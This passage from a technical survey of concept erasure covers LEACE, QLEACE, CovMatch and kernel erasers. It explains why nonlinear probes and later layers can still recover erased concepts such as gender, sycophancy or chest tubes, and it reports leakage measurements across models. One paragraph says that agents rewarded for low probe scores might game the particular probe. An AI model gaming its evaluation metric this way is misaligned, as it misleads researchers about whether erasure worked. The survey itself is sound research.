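Here m_i and Σ_i are the mean and covariance of the class, and the barred symbols are the targets that all classes share. The targets come from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another while moving it as little as possible. In one dimension, A_i is the target standard deviation divided by the class's own, and the target is the average of the class standard deviations. In the example the target is 2, so QLEACE doubles x in class A and multiplies it by 2/3 in class B. Both classes then have the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 2, so x no longer carries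 any information about the class.

QLEACE succeeds completely here because a mean and a variance fully determine a normal distribution, but real activations may not be normal. Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability in class A and follows a standard normal distribution in class B. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so QLEACE changes nothing and no quadratic predictor gains anything. But |x| is always 1 in class A and averages 0.80 in class B, so the same two hidden units again produce unequal class means. Predicting class A whenever |x| is at least 1, and class B otherwise, is correct 84% of the time. Six hidden units can compute the distance between |x| and 1, which is zero in class A and almost never zero in class B.

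Matching third and fourth moments would close this gap but leave others. ReLU is not a polynomial, so for any N, two classes can have the same moments up to order N and still differ in their average |x|. Higher-order moments also become too numerous to estimate. An activation with 768 entries has 295,296 distinct second-order moments and about 76 million third-order ones.

Photographs can still contain much of the information that distinguishes their categories when the categories have nearly the same mean and covariance. Quirke and Belrose used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of labelled photographs until the categories nearly matched in both, while keeping each photograph close to its original. People can still easily tell what the edited photographs show.

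QLEACE is also hard to use in practice because it gives each class its own map. Whoever applies the eraser must already know the class of every activation, and a model reading new text usually has no such labels. In the first example, no single affine map can equalize the two standard deviations without reducing x to a constant, because multiplying x by any nonzero number keeps them in the ratio 3 to 1. Quirke and Belrose's label-free variant removes only some of the differences between the class covariances. After applying LEACE, it deletes the directions along which they differ most, one at a time. CovMatch, a preprocessing step that Avitan and colleagues use, works similarly for a two-valued concept. It subtracts one class's covariance matrix from the other's and deletes the directions of the result's two leading eigenvectors. Their activations have between 768 and 5,376 entries, so many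 directions can still have unequal variances afterwards, and CovMatch does not address higher moments.

Class-specific maps can also add information about the class. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 in two categories of pictures, and equalizing the covariances raises the maximum to 1.1 in one category and lowers it to 0.9 in the other. Any pixel brighter than 0.9 must then come from the first category. Quirke and Belrose saw networks use such information when they trained image classifiers from scratch on erased versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. ConvNeXt and Swin, two modern architectures, at first learned more slowly on QLEACE-edited pictures than on any others. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited pictures, an effect Quirke and Belrose call backfiring.

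They measured the difficulty of learning by the area under the learning curve. The table gives their results for images with normalized pixel values. A smaller area means easier learning.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free QLEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain feed-forward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 11.41 |
| ConvNeXt | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 1.67 |

LEACE made the image categories harder to learn, though only slightly for ConvNeXt, and the networks could still learn them. These networks could adjust their weights to the erased images, which the later layers of a frozen transformer can't do. The experiment therefore shows that nonlinear networks can learn to read what LEACE leaves, but doesn't establish whether an existing network will.

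### When no later layer can recover the concept

Some forms of erasure do rule out recovery by every later layer. Let H stand for the activations of all tokens at the edited layer, taken together. Everything the network computes afterwards is some function f of H. Shannon's mutual information, I(H; Z), measures how much H reduces the uncertainty about the concept Z for a predictor with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality states that

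$$I\big(f(H);\,Z\big)\ \le\ I(H;\,Z)$$

for every function f. If H is statistically independent of Z, the right-hand side is zero, so no later layer and no probe can recover the concept. The reason is simple in this case. The chance that f(H) falls in some set is the chance that H is one of the inputs that f sends there, and independence makes that chance the same in every class.

The inequality also limits recovery when some information survives. In the first example, no stack of layers can exceed 74% accuracy from x. For two equally common classes, Pinsker's inequality limits accuracy to 1/2 + √(I/2), where I is the remaining information in nats. Even a hundredth of a bit could allow up to 56% accuracy.

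H has to cover everything that later layers receive, including special marker tokens and the number of tokens. If biographies of men are longer than biographies of women, length alone gives some information about gender, no matter how thoroughly an eraser removes it from the individual vectors.

Linear guardedness does not carry forward in the same way. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why. It defines usable information as the reduction in cross-entropy loss that the best predictor in a chosen family achieves by seeing X. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If the family is limited, computation can increase usable information. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could decrypt it, so the encrypted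 text and the plain text have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about. But a reader who can't break the cipher can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information for that reader.

Similarly, in the unequal-variance example, a ReLU layer raises linearly usable information from zero to a positive value without increasing mutual information. Linear guardedness at layer 6 means that linearly usable information is zero there, but the theory does not guarantee that it stays zero at layer 7.

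### Why independence at each token is not enough

The inequality requires all the activations together to be independent of the concept. Erasers usually edit one token's vector at a time, and even a perfect one can leave the concept recoverable from the combined vectors.

Suppose that in two-word sentences such as "dogs bark", the noun and the verb can each be singular or plural, and all four combinations are equally common. The concept Z is whether the two words agree. Let a be +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and let b record the form of the verb in the same way. The words agree when a = b, so Z is the exclusive-or of a and b, up to a change of sign. Suppose also that the noun's vector contains only a and the verb's only b. Knowing the form of just one word gives a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the two agree. Each vector is therefore independent of Z, and an eraser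 that works token by token has nothing to remove, whether it is linear or not.

One transformer layer is enough to recover Z. Attention adds the noun's number to the verb's vector, giving a + b, which is +2 or −2 when the words agree and 0 when they don't. The mean is 0 in both cases, so a linear predictor still gains nothing. Two hidden units in the feed-forward part then compute |a + b|, which is 2 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and a linear probe on this value recovers Z every time. Attention can also use the product ab, which is +1 when the words agree and −1 when they don't, because it sets its weights by multiplying transformed versions of two tokens' vectors.

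An unedited "She" at the start of a biography is a gap in coverage, and editing that token closes it. Here the eraser covers every token and the concept still gets through, because it lies in the relation between them. Gender in biographies is less exposed to this problem, since a single pronoun reveals it. Agreement, repetition or contradiction between two parts of a text would be more exposed. (In a real model, earlier layers would already have copied some of the noun's number into the verb's vector. An eraser could remove what the verb's vector reveals about agreement and still leave a and b recoverable from the pair.)

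Fitting an eraser to the whole text would take a lot of computation, since 100 tokens with 768 entries each make a vector of 76,800 numbers. Even then, LEACE would remove nothing, because neither a nor b covaries with Z, which is whether the two words agree. A quadratic predictor could still recover Z, since a and b have covariance +1 when the words agree and −1 when they don't. If a concept depends on the product of three such numbers, matching covariances between classes doesn't remove it either, because any two of the numbers together are independent of the concept.

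### The argument that linear erasure may suffice

These examples show what a later layer could do, but *LEACE* gives a reason to think that trained networks mostly don't do it. Belrose and colleagues note that interpretability research can usefully describe networks as encoding features in linear subspaces. They cite, among other work, Neel Nanda's analysis of a network trained on the board game Othello, which reported a linear model of the game inside the network. If a network stores a concept along certain directions, its later layers presumably learned to read those directions. Deleting them would leave the later layers with nothing they have learned to use, even if a nonlinear trace remains. Belrose and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that fundamentally nonlinear methods may not be necessary.

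They also conjecture that no tractable method can stop every nonlinear adversary from recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless it draws on detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. If they are right, linear erasure may be the best available option, but later layers may still use the nonlinear traces it leaves.

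The argument applies to a network whose weights stay fixed, not to new classifiers trained on the erased vectors. It may also fail if the network continues training with the erasers in place. Belrose and colleagues do not settle whether gradient descent would then learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear way, but QLEACE's backfiring shows that networks will use higher-order information when that lowers their loss.

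Even in a fixed network with linear features, a labelled concept can be nonlinear. In the two-word sentences, the noun's number and the verb's number each lie along a single direction, but agreement between them does not. So the argument is more convincing for a concept that the network represents as its own feature than for one that researchers define by combining several features.

The argument allows for nonlinear traces, so a nonlinear probe that finds gender in the erased activations would not count against it, but recovery by the network's own layers would. Suppose an engineer applies LEACE to every token after layer 6 and confirms, on texts not used for fitting, that a new linear probe does no better than a constant guess. The engineer then runs the remaining layers with their weights unchanged. If new linear probes beat a constant guess at layer 7, 8 or 9, the existing weights have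 probably turned a nonlinear trace, or a relation between tokens, into a form that a linear probe can read.

The estimation error that He and colleagues warn about could produce the same pattern, because later layers might amplify small differences in class means that remain on new texts. Refitting LEACE on several times as many examples would help separate the two explanations, because the leak should shrink if estimation error causes it but not if unequal spread does.

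Even if the concept could be recovered linearly at layer 9, the model might not use it. The model's output could provide stronger evidence against the argument. If swapping "he" for "she" changed the model's occupation predictions just as much after erasure as before, and in the same direction, linear erasure would have failed to stop the network from using gender.

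## Nonlinear probes on linearly erased activations

In theory, a concept can survive linear erasure in a nonlinear form. To find out how much survives in practice, researchers erase the concept from stored activations, then train new nonlinear probes on the erased activations. Avitan and colleagues take this protocol from Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 work on removing demographic attributes from text representations.

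Gonen and Goldberg (2019) made an early case for such tests in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They trained classifiers on word vectors from which other researchers had tried to remove gender, and the classifiers could still separate words with masculine associations from words with feminine ones. This doesn't show that the surviving information was nonlinear, because the common method at the time, deleting hand-picked directions, left plenty of information that a linear classifier could use. *Null It Out*, the INLP paper, isolates the nonlinear part better. After INLP had reduced a linear gender classifier on GloVe to chance, a small neural network still identified gender far above chance. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since INLP targets only linear classifiers.

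### Thirteen language models at half depth

Avitan and colleagues made the largest recent set of measurements, using LEACE and INLP as baselines for their nonlinear eraser, MANCE. They stored activations from the middle layer of each of 13 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. From these activations they erased gender in the biographies, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and the safety of a model's responses.

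Each concept had 12,000 examples, of which 7,200 were used to fit the eraser and train the probe, 2,400 to decide when to stop training, and 2,400 to test the probe. With 2,400 test examples, the probe's accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

After LEACE, leakage averaged 18.6 points over the 39 combinations of model and concept. It averaged 13.6 after INLP, and 8.9 after LEACE followed by CovMatch, which deletes the two directions whose variance differs most between the classes. The probe came within half a point of chance in 5 of the 39 combinations after LEACE, 8 after INLP and 16 after LEACE with CovMatch. The INLP figures are slightly flattering, because they come from whichever round leaked least without lowering accuracy on a control attribute, such as occupation, by more than 10 points. LEACE gets only one attempt. (Another comparison in the same paper puts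 INLP at 16.0.)

The averages hide large differences between concepts and between models. Each cell below gives leakage in points after LEACE alone, then after LEACE with CovMatch.

| Model | Sycophancy | Gender | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean of all 13 | 13.3 → 0.3 | 20.4 → 14.8 | 22.2 → 11.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5 → 0.0 | 35.0 → 25.5 | 32.7 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 28.2 → 24.9 | 24.9 → 0.0 |
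| Gemma-2-9B | 18.2 → 0.0 | 9.9 → 2.3 | 11.3 → 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.7 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 6.7 | 7.9 → 0.0 |

Nonlinear probes detect sycophancy only at chance in 12 of the 13 models after CovMatch deletes its two directions. The information LEACE left behind must therefore have depended on those directions, probably as a difference in spread. INLP, which deletes many directions, also reduced the leakage in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.3 points. LEACE alone left 37 points of leakage in Mistral-7B, so Avitan and colleagues' conclusion that linear methods already erase sycophancy doesn't hold for LEACE on its own.

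Gender is harder to erase. CovMatch removed about a quarter of the gender signal that LEACE leaves, and probe accuracy stayed above chance for every model. Deleting more than two directions removed no more of the signal and began to lower accuracy on the control attributes. The remaining signal may lie in higher moments or in small differences in variance across many directions, which 7,200 examples are too few to estimate well.

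With the same safety labels, CovMatch eliminates the leakage in Qwen2.5-1.5B but barely changes it in Llama-3.2-3B. Results from one model are therefore a poor predictor of what information linear erasure will leave in another.

### Why some of these readings are too low

In the table, the probe for Gemma-3-12B detected no gender information after LEACE but 6.7 points of it after CovMatch, which takes LEACE's output as its input and deletes more. By the data processing inequality, CovMatch cannot add information about gender, so the probe must have missed information that remained after LEACE.

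Its accuracy in that case was 53.9%, exactly the share of the most common label, which usually means that a classifier has given every example the same answer. In the other four combinations at chance after LEACE, all for sycophancy, accuracy also exactly matched the share of the most common label. The information may be truly absent in those cases, or the probe may never have started to learn.

The probe had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps. The probe that MANCE uses internally has four times as many hidden units and trains for 800 steps, so this test was weaker than the one used to fit the eraser. Someone trying to recover the erased information could use a larger probe and train it for longer.

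Results on photographs of faces show how much the apparent success of erasure can depend on the test. Avitan et al. and He et al. both applied LEACE to activations of CLIP, an image model, for photographs from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labeled with attributes such as smiling and baldness. Avitan et al. found that leakage averaged only 6.4 points and that 16 of the 40 attributes were at chance. He et al. trained a small neural network on the erased activations, and it reached an average AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on which of four image models produced the activations. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random photograph with the attribute higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

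Both results can be true. If 5% of faces have an attribute, always answering "no" is 95% accurate, and a probe that ranks photographs well may still be no more accurate. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the attribute is. He and colleagues also left out attributes rarer than 5%, and they trained their probes on about 23,000 photographs, compared with 1,200 in the other study. It isn't clear from the two studies how much of the discrepancy comes from the measure and how much from the extra data.

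### Estimation error

A nonlinear probe can also use linear information, such as the small differences between class means that LEACE leaves on new data. Some of the apparent nonlinear leakage could therefore come from estimation error.

To test for this, He and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same erased activations. They fitted LEACE on 768-dimensional activations from roughly 93,000 photographs and trained the probes on photographs of other people. A linear probe tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new people, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554. This slight linear trace can't account for a nonlinear probe's AUROC near 0.9.

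Avitan and colleagues had much less data relative to the size of their activations. According to He and colleagues' analysis, the squared size of the leftover mean difference grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. That ratio is about 0.008 for the photographs and 0.75 for the widest language model, which has 5,376 dimensions. But the language-model probes trained on the same examples used to fit the eraser, where the class means match exactly, so they had no linear trace to learn from. An outsider with newly labelled examples could also learn from the leftover difference, so estimation error probably makes the reported leakage, if anything, lower than what the outsider could recover.

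### Does the probe find information, or supply it?

Critics have long objected that nonlinear probes are flexible enough to learn the task themselves, as they did in Hewitt and Liang's experiments with random word labels. The probes could succeed there by memorizing labels because the same words appeared in the training and test sets.

Biographies and photographs rarely repeat in this way. If a probe beats chance by 20 points on people who weren't in its training data, their activations must contain information about the label, however large the probe is. A probe with 128 hidden units and activations of 5,376 numbers as input has about 688,000 weights in its first matrix alone, far more than the 7,200 training examples. It can easily overfit, but overfitting doesn't raise accuracy on new examples.

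This argument fails if related examples fall on both sides of the split. In their image data, He and colleagues kept all photographs of one person, and all X-rays of one patient, on the same side. Avitan and colleagues split their text examples at random, balancing only the labels. Their safety data consist of pairs of responses, and if several pairs answer the same prompt, a probe could learn to recognize the prompt. This problem is more likely to affect the safety results than the gender results.

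It is harder to tell whether the model could use the information the probe recovers. The next layer is large enough, since a transformer's feed-forward part typically has thousands of hidden units and the probe has only 128. But the probe was trained on the labels, while the next layer was trained to predict text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists the related problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

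Probe scores can also be used as an optimization target. d_model, a group that trains language-model agents for interpretability research, had its agents invent new erasure algorithms. In 2026 it reported on the forum LessWrong that these algorithms can outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes while keeping the edits just as surgical. That is plausible, since LEACE is not designed to defeat such probes and CovMatch already halves the leakage. But an agent rewarded for a low probe score might succeed by making the activations hard for that particular probe to train on. The Gemma-3-12B result shows that a probe can miss information even when nobody is trying to hide it, so any eraser found this way should be tested with probes not used in the search.

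In a comment on the d_model post, a reader reported how erasure affected a model's own predictions rather than a probe's. The reader had removed the differences between the class means for helices and strands, two structures that parts of a protein fold into, in the protein language model ESM-2. A further edit modelled on QLEACE, which also targets the spread and shape of the classes, lowered the likelihood that the model gave to the correct amino acid by 2%. The reader concluded that the model still used the shape of the classes. This is the right kind of evidence for whether a model uses the information, but a 2% drop is small, and without a comparison to a random edit of equal size, it could be damage that any such edit would cause.

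### Guessing the concept from a correlated label

A probe can also recover gender indirectly, from an attribute correlated with it, such as occupation. Suppose half the biographies describe women, and everyone is a nurse or a surgeon. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon is right 70% of the time. Occupation alone therefore gives 20 points of leakage above chance, about the same as the average for gender after LEACE in the 13 language models.

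LEACE stops an ordinary linear probe from exploiting this. A nonlinear probe may still be able to work out the occupation from the erased activation and infer gender from that. He and colleagues call this imputation. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the activations reveal about the concept among examples with the same task label. If *a* is the share of women who are nurses and *b* the share of men who are, the highest AUROC for gender that anyone can reach from occupation alone is

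$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|a-b|$$

which is 0.7 in the example. If the activations reveal nothing about gender beyond occupation, no probe can exceed this ceiling. A score above it therefore proves conditional leakage, but a score below it doesn't rule conditional leakage out.

In the chest X-ray experiment, a low attack score is misleading, because the activations still leak the erased concept. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so the ceiling is 0.886. After LEACE, the best attack on the activations of RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, reached 0.804, which is lower than anyone could score by knowing the diagnosis. But when the attacker also had the diagnosis, the AUROC among images with the same diagnosis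 was 0.771, only down from 0.870 before erasure. Most of that leakage was nonlinear, since logistic regression reached 0.606.

The overall score can hide this because AUROC compares pairs of images, one with a tube and one without. When the diagnosis and the tube are this strongly associated, at most 23% of those pairs share a diagnosis. An attack can rank the same-diagnosis pairs well and still get a modest overall score if it ranks the other pairs badly.

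The attack that reached an AUROC of 0.804 did not recover all the information about tubes that remained after erasure. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, but that of a neural network only from 0.918 to 0.897, so the diagnosis was still present in nonlinear form. He and colleagues used the neural network's score for collapsed lungs to rank images by whether they contained a tube. This ranking reached an AUROC of 0.880, although the network was trained without tube labels. The network was trained on about 11,000 images, while the attackers had about 2,800, of which only some 200 showed a tube. A probe trained on so few positive examples is likely to understate what an activation contains.

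The choice of probe also affected the conditional AUROC. For two other image models, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, the procedure for choosing between logistic regression and a neural network sometimes picked logistic regression and yielded 0.671 and 0.648. The neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

On the CelebA photographs, correlated labels explain very little of the leakage. He and colleagues examined 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly associated. After LEACE, the overall AUROC was on average only about 0.003 higher than the conditional AUROC. Measuring leakage as AUROC above 0.5, LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage. The same comparison is missing for the language models. Avitan and colleagues note that profession correlates strongly with gender in the biographies, but they did not measure leakage within professions, so some of their 20.4 points may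 come from imputation.

Whether imputation counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the erasure. An employer who wants to hide gender altogether has to worry about imputation. A hospital that shares X-ray activations so that others can detect collapsed lungs has already accepted that the diagnosis reveals something about tubes, and cares mainly about what else the activations reveal about them.

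Some linear edits can increase conditional leakage. He and colleagues tested a defence for medical images that regresses the activations on the sensitive attribute and subtracts the fitted part. For a two-valued attribute, this is the same operation as Oracle LEACE. The defence raised a neural network's conditional AUROC for chest tubes by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited activations. To see how this can happen, suppose female and male nurses start with identical activations. The edit subtracts the women's mean activation from each woman's activation and the men's mean from each man's. The means differ because the two groups contain different shares of nurses, so female and male nurses have different activations after the edit.

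Nonlinear erasure has the same conflict between global and conditional protection, because the earlier argument about the mean activations of nurses and surgeons also holds for their whole distributions. If women and men differ in their share of nurses, and activations are independent of gender both overall and within each occupation, then no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover occupation from them.

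## Kernel erasure and its test against other kernels

A nonlinear probe recovers an erased concept by combining entries of the activation, for instance by multiplying two of them. Kernel erasure computes such combinations and then applies linear erasure to them. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier kernel method in these terms before proposing a different kind of eraser.

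In the four-cluster example, women's biographies are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the class means are equal and a linear eraser changes nothing. But the product x1x2 is 1 for every woman's biography and −1 for every man's. If the product is added to the vector as an extra entry, the class means differ in that entry, and a linear eraser can delete it.

### Kernels and feature maps

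A feature map Φ turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, its features. The list quickly becomes unwieldy, but many methods use it only through inner products, and a kernel supplies those directly. It is a function κ(x, y) that equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y) without requiring anyone to compute either. For activations with two entries, the degree-2 polynomial kernel is

$$(1+x\cdot y)^2=1+2x_1y_1+2x_2y_2+x_1^2y_1^2+x_2^2y_2^2+2x_1x_2y_1y_2$$

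and the right-hand side is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y) for

$$\Phi(x)=\big(1,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2\big)$$

For a BERT activation x with 768 entries, Φ(x) has 296,065 features, but computing the kernel takes only 768 multiplications, a sum and a square. A kernel classifier scores an activation by a weighted sum of its similarities to training examples, f(x) = Σ β_m κ(x_m, x). This is equivalent to a linear classifier on the features.

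The Gaussian kernel, also called RBF, is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). It equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart, faster for larger γ. No finite list of features reproduces it. Instead, Φ(x) is a whole function, the bump κ(·, x) centred on x. Weighted sums of such bumps, and the limits of those sums, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Two bumps have inner product κ(x, y), and this rule fixes all other inner products in the space. It also gives the space its defining property, which N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, use throughout:

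$$\langle f,\ \Phi(x)\rangle=f(x)\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in the RKHS}$$

Evaluating f at x is thus linear in the features of x, even if f is highly nonlinear in x. A linear eraser that works in the RKHS protects against every function in it. For the degree-2 polynomial kernel, those functions are the quadratic polynomials.

### What equal means imply

The theorem in *LEACE* applies to kernel features as well as activations. Linear predictors do no better with the features than without them exactly when every feature has the same average in every class. For the degree-2 kernel, this means that the classes have equal means and covariances, which QLEACE ensures. x can still depend on the class, as in the earlier example where x is +1 or −1 in class A and standard normal in class B.

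The Gaussian kernel distinguishes those two classes. Averaging the bumps over a class gives a smoothed picture of its distribution. At zero, the average has height exp(−γ) in class A and 1/√(1 + 2γ) in class B, or 0.37 and 0.58 when γ = 1. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) calls a kernel characteristic if two distributions have the same average features only when they are identical, and reports that Gaussian and Laplace kernels have this property. The Laplace kernel uses distance where the Gaussian uses squared distance. According to *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* (2025), a bounded kernel is characteristic if it is universal, meaning that functions in its RKHS can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function that fades to zero far away.

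So if erased activations have equal average features in every class under a Gaussian kernel, activation and concept are independent, and no probe or later layer could recover the concept. Linear tools therefore seem able to achieve complete nonlinear erasure. But with γ = 0.1, the two heights in the example are 0.905 and 0.913, a difference small enough that a classifier could easily miss it.

### The kernelized game

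Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, moved the R-LACE game into kernel space. The classifier θ and the single direction w that the eraser deletes now both belong to the RKHS, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The paper argues that each player can restrict itself to weighted sums of the training examples' features, w = Σ α_n Φ(x_n) and θ = Σ β_n Φ(x_n). After the deletion, the classifier's score for an activation z is

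$$\sum_{m}\beta_m\left(\kappa(x_m,z)-\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\kappa(x_i,z)\,\kappa(x_m,x_j)}{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\kappa(x_i,x_j)}\right)$$

The first term is an ordinary kernel classifier, and the fraction subtracts the part of its output that comes from the direction w. The formula contains only kernel values, so it can be evaluated without computing the features.

Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that evaluating the game's objective takes on the order of N⁴ operations for N training examples, because the upper double sum has N² terms for each of N² pairs of examples. They consider this infeasible beyond a few hundred examples, and the 7,350 training words they used would require about three quadrillion terms. However, the upper double sum is the product of two single sums, so a more careful calculation needs only on the order of N² operations. The search over deleted directions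 is also not convex, a defect shared with the original R-LACE game.

The Nyström approximation deals with both difficulties. It compares each activation with 1,024 landmark examples and combines those similarities into 1,024 features whose inner products approximate the kernel. R-LACE, including its convex relaxation, can then run on these features almost as it would on ordinary activations. The erasure worked within this approximate kernel space. A new linear classifier trained on the erased features predicted gender with 50.59% accuracy, compared with 50.58% for always guessing the more common label.

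### Returning to an ordinary vector

Most uses of erasure need an activation vector, not a list of kernel features. In the four-cluster example, deleting the product feature leaves the activation (1, 1) with features (1, √2, √2, 1, 1, 0). No activation has these features, since the second and third require x1 = x2 = 1 and the last requires x1x2 = 0. Finding an activation to represent such a list of features is called the pre-image problem. N'konzi and Klus note that an exact solution may not exist. Early methods searched numerically for the activation with the closest features, but the search could be unstable and depended on its starting point. Other methods train a second model to predict the activation, as the software library scikit-learn does.

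Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network f with two hidden layers, of 512 and 300 units, to turn each original activation directly into its erased version. With P for the deletion in kernel space, the network minimizes

$$\big\|P\,\Phi(x)-\Phi(f(x))\big\|^2+\big\|(I-P)\,\Phi(f(x))\big\|^2$$

over the training examples, using the approximate features. The first term pulls the output's features towards the erased ones. The second penalizes any component that the output still has along the deleted direction. A skip connection adds the network's result to its input, so the network has to learn only the correction.

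For the four clusters, the best possible output moves the activation (1, 1) to (0.69, 0.69) and shrinks the other three corners towards the origin in the same way. The product of the two coordinates is now 0.48 for women and −0.48 for men, so gender is fully recoverable again, even by the kernel that erased it. Shrinking the square further would hide gender better but would move the other features too far from their targets.

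Denoising calls for a reconstruction close to the original, but such a reconstruction can restore an erased concept. N'konzi and Klus derive a closed-form pre-image for kernel PCA, a method for compressing and denoising data. For any kernel whose RKHS contains the functions that return a single entry of the activation, the reproducing property gives each entry as an inner product with the features. Applied to the four clusters, the same formula would return (1, 1) unchanged, and so restore the concept, because the deletion did not alter the features √2x1 and √2x2.

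### The test against other kernels

The main experiment used 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors, which Ravfogel and colleagues scaled to length 1. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" along the line joining those two words, labelled them male and female, and set aside 4,500 of the 15,000 for testing. Before erasure, classifiers using each of the kernels they tried predicted the label with more than 99% accuracy.

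They hypothesized that some kernel captures gender so completely that no nonlinear classifier could recover it after erasure under that kernel. To test this, they erased gender under seven types of kernel, mapped the results back to ordinary vectors and trained new adversaries on those vectors. Most adversaries were support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that can work with any kernel and that penalize large weights. In the first column of results below, the adversary used the same kernel and settings as the eraser. In the other columns, the adversary's settings were fixed and, for kernels that have settings, always differed from the eraser's. All figures are accuracies, averaged over several settings of the eraser and four runs.

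| Eraser's kernel | Same kernel | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 55% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 59% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 61% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 65% | 97% |
| Learned mixture | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 57% | 97% |
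| Uniform mixture | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 58% | 97% |

Erasure reduced accuracy to between 49% and 75% when the adversary used the same kernel, but the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace adversaries still reached between 89% and 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached 97% whichever eraser was used. Simai and colleagues warn that single-hidden-layer probes of about this size, common in earlier erasure tests, underestimate leakage, yet this one recovered almost everything. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reject their hypothesis.

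The kernel erasers had nearly the same results as the linear eraser. None of them did better than it against the polynomial adversary or the neural network. The sigmoid eraser did three or four points better than the linear eraser against the Gaussian and Laplace adversaries, but eleven points worse against the linear adversary.

Two adversaries missing from the table did poorly. An SVM with a uniform mixture of kernels scored between 49% and 64%, and one with the sigmoid kernel, tanh(γx·y + α), scored exactly 49% in every run, which suggests that it gave every word the same label. Ravfogel and colleagues were surprised that the sigmoid adversary was weaker than the linear one, but its settings probably explain this. With γ = 0.01, α = 0 and vectors of length about 1, the input to tanh lies between roughly −0.01 and 0.01, where tanh is almost linear. The sigmoid adversary was therefore effectively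 a linear one with its similarities shrunk a hundredfold, so the SVM's penalty on large weights dominated the training objective.

Erasure reduced some stereotyped associations. One version of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures how much closer men's first names lie to scientific fields than to artistic ones, compared with women's names. Its statistic fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on the eraser, and the linear eraser reached 0.74. Tests with words for career and family, and for art and mathematics, gave similar results. About half of the association remained in each case, and kernels offered no advantage over the linear eraser.

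The vectors otherwise changed little. The correlation between the similarity of two word vectors and human judgments of their similarity fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT vectors of biographies, erasure with the Gaussian kernel reduced the accuracy of profession prediction from 76.9% to 74.2%. This 2.7-point drop is larger than the 0.3-point drop with R-LACE on compressed BERT vectors, though the set-ups differ.

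### Why protection did not transfer

A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so if the class means had been equal in its feature space, the neural network would have failed too. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between feature maps. Changing the kernel, or only its settings, changes the features, so removing the linear separation between classes in one feature space may not remove it in another. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that the method is weak even within a single feature space, because linear erasure there stops only linear adversaries, and others can still exploit nonlinear patterns among the same features. They add that the approach would guarantee independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed.

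Different feature maps do explain part of the table. Linear erasure leaves products of entries alone, and even exact erasure under a degree-2 kernel would leave products of three. But this cannot be the whole explanation. (The argument from here on is an inference from the mathematics and the published figures. The 2022 paper does not make it.)

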